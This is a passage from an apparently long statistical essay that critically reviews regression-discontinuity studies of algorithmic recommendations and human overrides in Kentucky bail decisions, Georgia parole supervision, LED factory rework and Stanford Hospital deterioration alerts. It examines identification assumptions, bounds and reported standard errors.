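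ω = 7.9 ÷ 9.9 = 0.80,

so judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases.

At the moderate–high cutoff, the jump before the law now becomes ωL + F, since the label could affect only the judges who heard it. Subtracting this from the later jump gives

6.2 = R + (1 − ω)L, or R = 6.2 − 0.2L.

The exact value of L is unknown, but the earlier jump, 6.5 = 0.8L + F, helps bound it. Neither a high label nor a felony record should make judges more lenient, so L and F can't be negative, and L must lie between 0 and 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% over the base of 16%, which is Albright's main result.

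These bounds cover the uncertainty about L and nothing else. They treat the estimated jumps as exact, although the ones from before the law are noisy, and they depend heavily on ω. For any value of ω, the lower bound is

6.2 − 6.5 × (1 − ω) ÷ ω.

It falls to zero when ω is about 0.51. If judges had used risk levels in only half of cases, the new predictions could explain the whole effect at the cutoff.

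The figure of 0.80 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the label causes the entire jump at the low–moderate boundary. Defendants' histories might also change abruptly there, as they do at the other cutoff. If differences in the defendants accounted for 5 points of the jump in both periods, the label's effect would be 2.9 points before the law and 4.9 after it. That would make ω about 0.59 and lower the bound for the recommendation to 1.7 points. The calculation also assumes that judges used risk levels equally often at both boundaries, and that those who hadn't used them reacted like the others once they had to.

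Albright's second test is simpler and, in some ways, more convincing. It covers only defendants arrested for a misdemeanour who had a score of 0, meaning no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factor on the checklist. A judge can tell that such a defendant is low risk without being told. If the law worked only by informing judges of the risk level, it should hardly have affected these cases. Yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

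This is strong evidence that the recommendation itself mattered, but it can't confirm the 30–40% figure because these defendants make up only 7% of cases and are as far from the cutoff as possible.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright 2024), an earlier version of the paper, put the effect for marginal cases at 50%, and the Minneapolis Fed's magazine repeated that number. The 2025 version is better because it separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the greater use of risk levels.

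### Blame or information

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that a judge's mistakes are visible only when a released defendant commits a crime, because nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to be harsh. After HB463, a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature.

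In Albright's model, a judge demands money when

chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct.

The chance of detention is the chance that the defendant can't pay, and misconduct means a new arrest or a missed court date. The costs are the criticism that the judge expects in each case. Suppose that a defendant's chance of detention is 50% and its cost is 20, and that the chance of misconduct is 15% and its cost is 100. The left side is 10 and the right side is 15, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation reduces the cost of misconduct to 60, the right side falls to 9 and the judge grants lenient bail, even though the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

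If a recommendation only conveyed the risk level, the 15% would not change for a judge who already knew that level, and neither would the decision. The two theories therefore make different predictions for Kentucky, and the rise in lenient bail counts against the second theory, that recommendations only convey risk.

The evidence for blame as the explanation is less clear, because three other explanations also predict more lenient bail for low and moderate risk and no change for high risk. Judges knew that "moderate" meant riskier than "low", but not what probability of misconduct it stood for. A recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants might have persuaded them that the probability was lower than they had thought. Albright's model leaves out this kind of learning. Judges may also have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree with the recommendation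 than to give even a short reason for departing from it. Learning is the least plausible of the three for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors.

The direct evidence on blame is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites reports that after New York reformed bail, judges told people in court that the law forced them to release defendants. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a qualitative study of four large American criminal courts, examines how judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of risk scores.

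The 2024 version of Albright's paper finds that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded to it less. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in more racially mixed places. That is possible, but judges who handle more Black defendants could differ from other judges in many other ways, including how crowded their jails are and what they think of the law.

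A sharper test would compare times when judges have more or less reason to fear blame. If Albright is right, the recommendation should have a larger effect on judges' decisions shortly before they face an election, or after a released defendant has committed a widely reported crime. A wish to obey the legislature wouldn't obviously grow at those times.

Evidence from elsewhere at least suggests that recommendations can have large effects. David Hausman found that release rates fell by half when US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their detention tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the recommendations alone. Bushway, Owens and Piehl found in 2012 that judges passed different sentences when someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Those recommendations came from a worksheet, which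 suggests that the effect doesn't depend on judges' attitudes to algorithms.

### Misconduct is visible only after release

These results don't show whether judges' decisions improved. Albright measures whether judges required money bail, and a judge who follows good and bad recommendations alike would produce the same jump at the cutoff. To measure accuracy, a researcher needs to know which defendants would commit misconduct if released, but courts observe this only for those released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the selective label problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in courts.

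Assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score is unreliable if judges notice things that the score leaves out. Suppose a judge jails the most dangerous of ten defendants with 13 points. The other nine are safer, so their record understates the risk of releasing all ten.

Comparing misconduct rates among released defendants on the two sides of the cutoff is also misleading, for the same reason as with the undone reverts on Wikipedia. Suppose that out of every 100 defendants at the cutoff, 60 go free without a recommendation and 15 of them commit misconduct. With a recommendation, 66 go free and 16 commit misconduct. The rate among released defendants falls from 25% to about 24%, even though one more defendant commits misconduct.

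Per 100 cases, including those where the defendant stayed in jail, the recommendation leads to 6 more releases and 1 more case of misconduct. By continuity, the share of defendants who would misbehave if released is the same on both sides of the cutoff, so the 6 extra releases consist, on balance, of 1 person who misbehaves and 5 who don't. The jumps at the cutoff therefore identify the change in both kinds of error, 1 more harmful release and 5 fewer needless detentions, but not the total number of needless detentions.

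However, it would be a mistake to count these as a net gain of four correct decisions. Most defendants in the example would attend court and commit no offence if released, so by that measure the most accurate policy is to release everybody. Whether five people's freedom is worth one additional offence or missed court date is a value judgement, and the legislature implicitly made it when it chose the cutoff.

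We also can't tell from the count whether judges chose the right six people to release, because that depends on how many of the 34 who stayed in jail under the recommendation would have misbehaved. If only 5% would have, judges passed over many safer candidates, whereas a rate of 60% would mean they chose well.

Many defendants pay money bail and go home. With a recommendation, some of them go home without paying, so they no longer lose money if they miss a court date. Any misconduct that results would add to the jump in misconduct even though the recommendation didn't cause their release. The exclusion restriction would then fail, and dividing the jump in misconduct by the jump in releases would overstate how dangerous the newly released defendants were.

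Some courts assign cases to judges at random, which gives researchers another way to learn about jailed defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in a 2018 study described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Lenient judges release many defendants whom strict judges would jail, and those defendants' behaviour shows how the strict judges' detainees might have acted. The method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about them. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce either crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

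Those gains are for a rule that replaces the judge, but a recommendation leaves the decision to the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. This estimate covers only the overrides, so it doesn't show how many decisions the recommendation changed.

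Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment for judges, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received it agreed with its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway, so the 70% doesn't measure the assessment's influence.

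Dyevre and Shahvaroughi infer from this null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial makes very large effects on errors unlikely, but it could easily have missed effects like the one in the example. With two groups of equal size and misconduct in about 30% of cases, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 4 percentage points. An increase or decrease of one case of misconduct per 100 would be well within that margin.

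## Overrides by parole officers in Georgia and by operators in LED manufacturing

A jump at a cutoff shows what a recommendation changes, but not whether people are right to override it, because those who override it handle the same cases the same way on both sides of the cutoff.

Parole officers supervise people after their early release from prison. Suppose software recommends standard supervision for parolees who score below a cutoff and high supervision, with more frequent meetings, for the rest. Officers may choose either level. In an invented example of 100 parolees at the cutoff, officers would put 30 under high supervision and 20 under standard supervision whatever the software recommends, and would follow the recommendation for the other 50.

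| Parolees per 100 | Just below the cutoff (standard recommended) | Just above the cutoff (high recommended) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 always high | high (override) | high |
| 50 compliers | standard | high |
| 20 always standard | standard | standard (override) |

Crossing the cutoff raises the number of people under high supervision from 30 to 80 and lowers the number of overrides from 30 to 20. The same decision to put one of the original 30 under high supervision counts as an override just below the cutoff and as following the recommendation just above it.

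Suppose high supervision makes each of the 50 compliers 10 percentage points less likely to be arrested. Arrests then fall by 5 per 100 at the cutoff. Dividing by the 50-point jump in high supervision gives −10 points, the correct effect for the compliers. Dividing by the change in overrides instead would give a meaningless estimate of the effect of overriding, because the whole fall in arrests comes from parolees whom officers never override. Overrides fall by 10 points at the cutoff, so the result would be −5 ÷ −0.10 = +50 points, as if each override made an arrest 50 points more likely.

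In economists' terms, the cutoff is not a valid instrument for overriding. An instrument changes a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Crossing the cutoff affects arrests through the 50 compliers without any override, which violates the exclusion restriction. It also removes 30 overrides and creates 20 others, which violates monotonicity. If each of the two fixed groups had 25 parolees, the override rate wouldn't jump and the ratio would be undefined.

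Researchers can observe how the 30 fare under high supervision, since they are the only parolees just below the cutoff who get it, but not how they would have fared under standard supervision. To measure the effect of the overrides, researchers need another source of variation in officers' decisions about people with the same recommendation.

### Parole supervision in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) tries to measure the effect of overrides in Georgia, where parolees have a risk score from 1 to 10. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The level determines how often parolees must report to an officer and whether they must do so in person. In a *harsh override*, the officer chooses a stricter level than recommended, and in a *lenient override*, a less strict one.

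The data cover people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015. Assamidanov and Powell keep the 8,352 people who scored 5, 6, 8 or 9, the scores next to the two cutoffs. The scores are whole numbers, so the study can't get closer to a cutoff than an Allegheny study that used the displayed scores. Officers overrode the recommendation in 2,195 cases, or 26%.

The paper's summary table lists 1,254 harsh overrides and 941 lenient ones, but its breakdown by recommended level adds up to 941 harsh and 1,254 lenient. The breakdown is almost certainly right, because only those counts reproduce the averages the paper reports for the whole sample.

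| Recommended level | Officer's decision | Cases | Arrested within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | followed | 1,771 | 54.5% |
| Standard | harsh override | 371 | 51.8% |
| High | followed | 2,979 | 63.3% |
| High | harsh override | 570 | 56.3% |
| High | lenient override | 943 | 62.4% |
| Specialised | followed | 1,407 | 68.1% |
| Specialised | lenient override | 311 | 66.6% |

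The main regression estimates how much the arrest rate differs between parolees for whom officers overrode the recommendation and those for whom they followed it. Each row of the next table adds a set of controls to those above it. Estimates are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls added | Harsh override | Lenient override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −7.4 (1.3) | +1.5 (1.2) |
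| Demographics | −8.0 (1.3) | +1.1 (1.2) |
| Criminal history | −6.0 (1.3) | −0.5 (1.2) |
| Conditions of parole | −6.6 (1.4) | −1.0 (1.2) |
| Activities under supervision | −5.2 (1.4) | −1.1 (1.1) |

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that harsh overrides reduce reoffending, and that lenient ones save officers' time without increasing it.

The −7.4 is the arrest rate after harsh overrides (54.5%) minus the rate where officers followed the recommendation (61.9%). This comparison is unfair because an officer can't give a harsh override to someone already recommended for the strictest level, so the riskiest parolees appear only in the comparison group. Among people with the same recommendation, the gap is 2.7 points at the standard level and 7.0 at the high level, an average of 5.3. More than a quarter of the original gap therefore disappears before any adjustment for the parolees' histories.

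The standard errors also look too small. With groups of 941 and 6,157, a simple comparison of arrest rates should have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Even so, the gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance. The gap comes mainly from the 570 people whom officers moved from high to specialised supervision. For those moved from standard to high, the gap is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.9, so it could easily be noise.

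The last row of controls makes the estimate less trustworthy because it includes events during parole, which the level of supervision can affect. According to the National Institute of Justice, which released Georgia parole data for its 2021 *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, the records of these events stop when a parolee is arrested. Someone arrested in the second month has had little time to attend programmes or move house, so these controls partly reflect the outcome.

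### How officer assignment could help

The paper's stated solution is random assignment of officers to parolees. This would provide the missing variation, because some officers are stricter than others. Consider parolees just below the cutoff, for whom the software recommends standard supervision. Suppose strict officers put 40% of them under high supervision and lenient officers 20%. If chance decides who gets which officer, the two groups of parolees are comparable. If 58% of the strict officers' parolees are arrested and 60% of the lenient officers', the effect of high supervision is

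(58 − 60) ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = −10 percentage points.

This is the effect of a harsh override, since everyone in the comparison was recommended for standard supervision. It applies to the 20 in every 100 parolees whose supervision level depends on the officer, not to those whose recommendation even a lenient officer would override. The same comparison just above the cutoff would give the effect of a lenient override.

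Researchers usually measure an officer's strictness from decisions about all that officer's other parolees, so that one person's case can't influence both the measure and the outcome. The cutoff has only a modest role. Researchers use it to identify which recommendation each person received, and officers' judgements are most likely to differ in borderline cases.

### Testing the officer design

Assamidanov and Powell don't make this comparison. Their regression includes indicators for harsh and lenient overrides and the controls listed above, but no variable for the officer or the officer's strictness. Even if Georgia had assigned officers at random, the regression would still compare parolees whom officers chose to override with those they didn't, and those choices wouldn't be random.

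Assamidanov and Powell also give no evidence that assignment was random. They say that assignment is often not random, then present randomised assignment as their own innovation without describing how anyone carried it out. Their description of the data closely matches the National Institute of Justice's public file, which doesn't identify agencies or officers. If they used that file, they couldn't have tested whether assignment was random.

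The Georgia study reports two balance checks. In the first, parolees just above and just below the score cutoffs have similar criminal records. That similarity supports using the cutoffs to study the effect of the algorithm's recommendation, but not the effect of overrides. This check omits age, time in prison and earlier felony arrests, all of which the algorithm uses. The second check compares overridden parolees with the rest, and the two groups differ clearly. For example, harsh overrides are more common for men and for people with earlier violent convictions.

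Better evidence would look like Pennsylvania's. According to *Parole Officer Effects on Reentry* (LaForest-Tucker, 2023), the state sent each parolee to a unit based on address and special needs, and then to whichever officer in that unit had the smallest caseload. Within a unit, the choice of officer therefore depended on timing rather than on the parolee. Parolees often change officers later, so LaForest-Tucker uses the first one assigned. This precaution would be especially important in Georgia. Specialised caseloads there are capped at 50 people, compared with an average of 123 for other officers, so a parolee moved to specialised supervision may well get a new officer because of the override.

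Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge that officers don't choose at random, but they argue that officers reserve harsh overrides for riskier people, so the true reduction in arrests is probably even larger than estimated. The averages in their data cast doubt on this. Parolees with harsh overrides had more violent convictions than those for whom officers followed the recommendation (0.49 against 0.29), but they were slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies (5.1 against 5.6) and drugs (1.3 against 1.9). Officers may have been guarding against rare but serious crimes, whereas the study counts any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour, so the people who worried officers most could still have been less likely than average to be arrested. Adding criminal history to the regression shrinks the estimate from −8.0 to −6.0, as one would expect if officers were choosing people with a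 lower risk of arrest.

A study that did use officer assignment would also have to assume that officers affect arrests only through the supervision level. Strict officers may also be worse at helping people find work, or quicker to report a missed meeting. Pennsylvania is a good place to test this assumption because the state sets the level almost entirely by score, so differences between officers' results must mostly come from something other than the level. LaForest-Tucker finds that officers there affect minor parole violations and employment but have little effect on arrests. That makes the assumption fairly plausible for arrests, though not for violations. But a Danish study that LaForest-Tucker cites found that officers affected reoffending, so Georgia would need its own test.

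Monotonicity requires a strict officer to be at least as strict as a lenient one with every parolee. This could fail if one officer is tough on people with violent records and relaxed about drug users, and another is the reverse. An officer's overall override rate would be a particularly bad measure of strictness, because an officer who makes many harsh overrides may also make many lenient ones. *Parole Supervision on the Margins* (LaForest-Tucker, 2024) applies a partial check to the officials who decide on early release, and finds that those who are lenient overall are also lenient within separate groups, such as people convicted of different types of crime. Passing this check doesn't prove that monotonicity holds for every individual, but failing it would rule monotonicity out.

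### Arrests that depend on supervision

Supervision can change the number of arrests without changing how people behave. An officer who meets a parolee more often may discover crimes that would otherwise go unnoticed, which leads to more arrests. Closer supervision can also reduce arrests, because officers who find more parole violations may send more people back to prison, where they have little opportunity to be arrested again.

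This second effect could be large. Suppose stricter supervision sends 10 more of every 100 parolees back to prison for most of the three years, and 6 of those 10 would otherwise have been arrested. The recorded arrest rate would then fall by up to 6 percentage points, about the size of the Georgia estimate, even if nobody outside prison commits fewer crimes.

*The Impacts of Parole Supervision* provides evidence that supervision itself causes returns to prison. It studies a reform in Illinois that cut some parole terms from 12 months to 6. Fewer people went back to prison for breaking parole conditions, while returns for new crimes didn't change. A study of overrides should therefore count returns to prison and time spent there as separate outcomes.

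Results at Pennsylvania's cutoffs give little reason to expect stricter supervision to reduce arrests in general. LaForest-Tucker estimates that moving from one meeting every three months to one a month lowers reoffending by around 10%, but that moving to two a month raises it by around 5%. A few parolees got a different level from the one their score indicated, so these are effects of crossing the cutoff rather than of supervision itself. Georgiou had earlier found no effect at either of two similar cutoffs in Washington State. These results don't directly contradict the Georgia finding, because officers might be good at picking the people who benefit from closer supervision.

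But Assamidanov and Powell's estimates wouldn't show that skill even if they were causal. If specialised supervision reduced everyone's risk of arrest by 5 points, harsh overrides would have the same effect even if officers chose people at random. To show that officers' judgement helps, researchers would have to find a larger benefit for the people officers chose than for similar people they didn't choose. An average could also hide big differences between officers. Angelova and colleagues find that most bail judges' overrides are no better than random, while the best 10% of judges outperform the algorithm. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, those judges also saw reports on the information behind each score. Some overrides may have given extra weight to facts the algorithm had already counted. Georgia's officers could make the same mistake with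 violent records, since earlier arrests for violence are part of the score.

In the doctoral dissertation *Essays on Crime and Law*, Assamidanov (2024) includes a later version of the study and still concludes that stricter supervision significantly lowers reoffending when officers tailor it to the person. The 2023 version supports a narrower claim, that people with harsh overrides were arrested less often than people with similar records and no override. It is unknown whether the overrides caused the difference.

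### A recommendation from two scores

Factory operators who make white LEDs also override recommendations, but only in one direction, which makes the cutoff more informative. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues, 2025) uses LED production data. Schwarz works for the manufacturer ams Osram.

A white LED is a blue LED coated with layers of phosphor, which shift its colour towards white. The factory coats the LEDs in lots of 784 and then measures the colour of some of them. If the colour is off target, an operator can *rework* the lot by adding a correction layer to all 784. The outcome is the yield, the share of LEDs with the right colour at the end of production.

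The system recommends rework only if two scores are both above their cutoffs. The distance score measures how far the lot's average colour is from the target, and the yield score estimates how much rework would improve the yield. A lot can have a poor average colour and still gain nothing from rework, because the extra layer shifts all the LEDs together and can't make an uneven lot more uniform.

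Operators sometimes overrode a recommendation to rework a lot, but they didn't rework lots without one. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that operators had more information about the likely yield than the system, since the yield score uses only a sample of each lot. Operators may also have been short of time. The data don't show which explanation is right, and an override would be a sign of good judgement only if the first is.

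### Never-takers who aren't overrides

With two scores, a lot may go without rework either because an operator declined or because the other score ruled it out. Schwarz and colleagues sort lots by asking what would happen to each one if the cutoff of a given rule moved:

| Category | When operators would rework the lot |
| --- | --- |
| Complier | exactly when the rule calls for it |
| Always-taker | at every cutoff |
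| Never-taker | at no cutoff |
| Defier | exactly when the rule doesn't call for it |
| Indecisive | in line with the rule at some cutoffs but not at others |

A lot's category depends on the rule in question. Take a lot whose yield score is too low for rework. Moving the distance cutoff makes no difference to it, so it is a never-taker with respect to the distance rule, even if the operator obeys the system completely. A lot with a high yield score that the operator declines to rework is a never-taker too, but only this one is an override. (If the system recommended rework when *either* score was high, a lot with a high yield score would be an always-taker of the distance rule.)

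Suppose 100 lots are at the distance cutoff, and 40 of them have yield scores too low for the system to recommend rework. Above the cutoff, the system recommends rework for the other 60, and operators rework 45 and decline 15. Rework raises the yield of the 45 by 4 percentage points on average.

| | Jump in average yield | Jump in rework | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 100 lots | 1.8 points | 45 points | 4 points |
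| The 60 lots with high yield scores | 3.0 points | 75 points | 4 points |

Leaving out the 40 lots doesn't change the estimated effect on compliers, because that effect is the jump in yield divided by the jump in rework, and both jumps grow by the same factor. Schwarz and colleagues prove this for never-takers and always-takers in general. The proof assumes that average outcomes within each category, and the mix of categories, don't change abruptly at the cutoff. It also assumes that there are no defiers or indecisive lots and that the recommendation affects yield only through rework. Leaving out never-takers can make the estimate more precise, because their yields only add noise.

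The researcher has to identify these lots by something other than the operator's decision. The yield score works because the system calculates it before the operator decides. Dropping the 15 declined lots would make the two sides of the cutoff no longer comparable, because nobody knows which lots just below it an operator would have declined.

### What one-sided overrides reveal

If operators sometimes decline recommended rework but never add rework that wasn't recommended, every lot reworked just above the cutoff is a complier, and the fuzzy ratio gives the average effect of rework on all of those lots. In the parole example, 30 of the 80 people under high supervision just above the cutoff would have had it even below the cutoff, so the ratio gives the average effect for only the other 50.

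The effect of rework on the 15 declined lots is still unknown, because operators don't rework them on either side of the cutoff. But their final yield is visible, and it can be compared with what the other 45 would have achieved without rework. Suppose the average yield of the 60 lots is 80% just below the cutoff, and the 15 declined lots just above it average 88%. Without rework, the other 45 would then average

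(60 × 80% − 15 × 88%) ÷ 45 = 77.3%.

The operators were therefore declining to rework lots that were already better than average. Since yield can't exceed 100%, rework could have raised the yield of these lots by at most 12 percentage points on average. It could also have damaged them, in which case the operators were right to decline, but we can't tell from the cutoff whether it would have.

### Simulated operators

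Schwarz and colleagues describe three kinds of operator and simulate two of them. The *acknowledging* operator follows every recommendation. The *cautious* operator reworks a lot only if the system recommends it and a fuller estimate, based on every LED in the lot, predicts a gain. The *reasonable* operator ignores the system's yield score and uses only the fuller estimate, even if that means reworking a lot the system would leave as it is.

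The reasonable operator makes the best use of the information but is the hardest to fit into the theory. Suppose the system estimates a gain of 2 points from rework and the operator's fuller estimate is 3. If the yield cutoff is 1, both estimates support rework, and if it is 4, neither does. At 2.5, only the operator's does, so the lot is indecisive and the proof doesn't apply. This happens partly because the definition is strict and considers every possible cutoff, although only those near the actual one matter for the estimate. Schwarz and colleagues note that a more local definition would help. They leave this operator out of the simulations, partly because the factory data contain no rework against the system's advice.

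For the cautious operator, they ran 250 simulations of 10,000 lots each and compared the estimates with the true effects, which are known in the simulation. The table gives the results for the fuzzy ratio without other controls. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Cutoff | Lots used | Average bias | Standard error | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
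| Distance | all | −0.3 points | 1.1 points | 97% |
| Distance | only those with high yield scores | 0.0 | 1.2 | 95% |
| Yield | all | −1.9 | 1.2 | 52% |
| Yield | only those with high distance scores | 0.0 | 0.9 | 97% |

Leaving out the known never-takers made little difference at the distance cutoff but made the estimate usable at the yield cutoff. With all lots included, the jump in rework at the yield cutoff was probably too small to divide by safely. Using machine learning to add controls made this problem worse, and one version had an average standard error of 69,000 percentage points for an outcome that can only range from 0 to 100.

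Combining the two scores into a single distance from the boundary didn't work well either. Without other controls, one such method's intervals contained the true effect less than half the time. Even a good estimate of this kind would average over both boundaries, so a manager couldn't tell from it which cutoff to move.

The simulation also shows how overrides can affect the jump. Rework at the distance cutoff slightly reduced yield on average, and it did more harm with the acknowledging operator than with the cautious one, who spared some lots that rework would have damaged. This isn't evidence that real operators do the same, since Schwarz and colleagues gave the simulated operator better information from the start.

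### Results from the factory

The real data cover 9,103 lots. At the distance cutoff, the estimated effect of rework on compliers was a 3.9-point gain in yield, with a standard error of 4.2. Leaving out lots with low yield scores gave almost the same estimate, 3.7 points, and lowered the standard error to 3.1, but neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

Schwarz and colleagues also tried five ways of adjusting for other characteristics of the lots and for the factory's workload. With the most elaborate adjustment, the estimate was 11.0 points (standard error 5.0) for all lots and 7.7 points (3.2) excluding lots with low yield scores. All 12 estimates for compliers are positive, but only four have intervals that exclude zero. All 12 intervals for the effect of crossing the cutoff, as opposed to rework itself, include zero.

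The simulated result had the opposite sign, which Schwarz and colleagues attribute to how they calibrated the simulation. The two results would lead a manager to move the cutoff in opposite directions.

A test with false cutoffs is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The estimated effect of crossing the real cutoff was 3.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 8.0. The estimate was 0.3 at a lower false cutoff and 4.1 at a higher one, where the recommendation doesn't change. Schwarz and colleagues describe both estimates at the false cutoffs as close to zero, but 4.1 is slightly larger than the estimate at the real cutoff. The intervals at the higher false cutoff and the real cutoff both include zero. The data are therefore compatible with a real benefit from rework, but also with noise or a curved relationship between distance and yield.

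The study doesn't estimate whether operators were right to decline. A factory could find out much more easily than a parole agency, by reworking a random sample of the declined lots and comparing their final yield with that of the rest. If the reworked lots had lower yields, the overrides were protecting yield. The factory could also record why operators declined each lot, to separate lots they judged unsuitable from lots nobody had time to rework.

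## Deterioration alerts at Stanford Hospital

Unlike in the LED factory, where a high score led to one specific action, another layer of phosphor, a high score at Stanford Hospital in California prompts a conversation between a nurse and a doctor, who then decide what to do. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) uses the cutoff that triggers this conversation to estimate whether the conversation keeps patients from getting worse.

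### The alert and the huddle

The score is the Epic Deterioration Index, part of the records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Every 15 minutes, a logistic regression combines 31 clinical measures into a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a higher risk that the patient will die, have a cardiac arrest, move to intensive care or need a rapid response team. Rapid response teams are the critical-care staff a ward calls when a patient suddenly declines.

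Stanford chose a cutoff of 65 after testing the index on 6,232 hospital stays. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) reports that at this cutoff, about one in five flagged patients deteriorated within the next 6 to 18 hours, and the flag missed four in five of the patients who deteriorated. Staff see only a high-risk flag, not the score. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model was too weak to justify showing the score, because staff might read too much into differences between high scores. Hiding the score makes the cutoff easier to interpret than those in Allegheny and Broward counties, where a displayed number could change along with the label.

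When a patient's score reaches 65, the nurse and doctor get an alert on their mobile devices. Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023) describes the next steps. The nurse assesses the patient with the charge nurse, who runs the shift, and then holds a "huddle" with the doctor within two hours, in person or by phone. Following a checklist, they agree on the likely reason for the decline, check vital signs, oxygen needs and the patient's wishes about resuscitation, agree on any changes to care, and plan what to do if the patient gets worse. The procedure requires a huddle even if they disagree with the prediction, but it doesn't require any particular treatment.

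### A fall of 10 points

The hospital introduced the alerts on four general medical units between January and October 2021. The study covers the 9,938 adults who stayed on these units while the alerts were running, up to November 2022. The score changes throughout a stay, so Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score before any escalation or death. An *escalation* is a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Using the highest score can bias the estimate if an alert affects later scores. The main analysis uses the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the cutoff.

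| Outcome | Bandwidth | Jump (percentage points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation, main analysis | 7.0 | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation, bandwidth from the formula | 6.1 | −11.9 | −22.3 to −1.5 |
| Escalation, curves instead of straight lines | 10.2 | −14.3 | −26.0 to −2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.0 | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | 8.2 | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
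| Death in hospital | 9.7 | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Escalation or death | 8.2 | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Escalation, no alerts running (placebo) | 10.9 | +2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

Gallo and colleagues treated the design as sharp, although patients receiving only comfort care didn't qualify for the intervention. They couldn't identify these patients in the data, so they kept them in the analysis. If reaching 65 made no difference to these patients, the effect on those who did qualify is somewhat larger than the table shows.

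The placebo estimate comes from 1,731 patients whose scores the software calculated but didn't show to staff. Subtracting it from the main estimate, as Albright did with the earlier jump in Kentucky, gives −13.1 points, with an interval from about −25 to −1.5. The placebo therefore gives no sign that escalations naturally drop at 65. It can't detect problems that arise only once alerts begin, such as the alerts' effect on later scores.

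### Few patients near the cutoff

Fewer than a tenth of the 9,938 patients were close enough to the cutoff to be included in the regression, which gives those at the edge of the band almost no weight. The main confidence interval implies a standard error of about 4.9 points. A randomised trial with two equal groups would need at most about 410 patients to match that precision, or about 260 if a fifth of them had an escalation.

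With so little data, an estimate has to be larger than about 9.6 points to be significant. If the alert prevented 4 escalations per 100 patients, only about one study in eight of this size would find a significant reduction, and the estimates in those studies would all be more than twice the true effect. The Stanford estimate is only just above the threshold, so the true effect may well be smaller than 10 points.

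The reported intervals are centred on the estimates, which suggests that they are ordinary intervals rather than robust bias-corrected ones. Robust intervals are usually wider, and the main interval ends only 0.8 points from zero, so a robust version could easily include zero.

Gallo and colleagues also set the main bandwidth by hand. They used 7 instead of the formula's 6.09 because they thought an outlier below the cutoff had distorted the formula's result. Researchers can choose a bandwidth by hand to get a flattering result, but this choice made the estimate smaller.

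The results in wider bands are more worrying. The estimates favoured the alert at every bandwidth from 1 to 15 points, but the intervals included zero beyond 9 points. Extra patients normally make an interval narrower, so the estimate must have moved towards zero. Perhaps the risk of escalation rises steeply just below 65, and straight lines fitted across a wide band miss the rise. The larger estimate from the curved fit is consistent with that. But a few unusual patients just below the cutoff could produce the same pattern, and the outlier makes this hard to rule out. Repeating the analysis without the patients closest to 65 would help distinguish the two explanations.

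Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, notes that Goulden and three members of the Stanford team later exchanged letters in the same journal about the choice of bandwidth and the delay between a patient first crossing the cutoff and reaching their highest score. In the original paper, Gallo and colleagues report little or no such delay for patients within 7 points of the cutoff.

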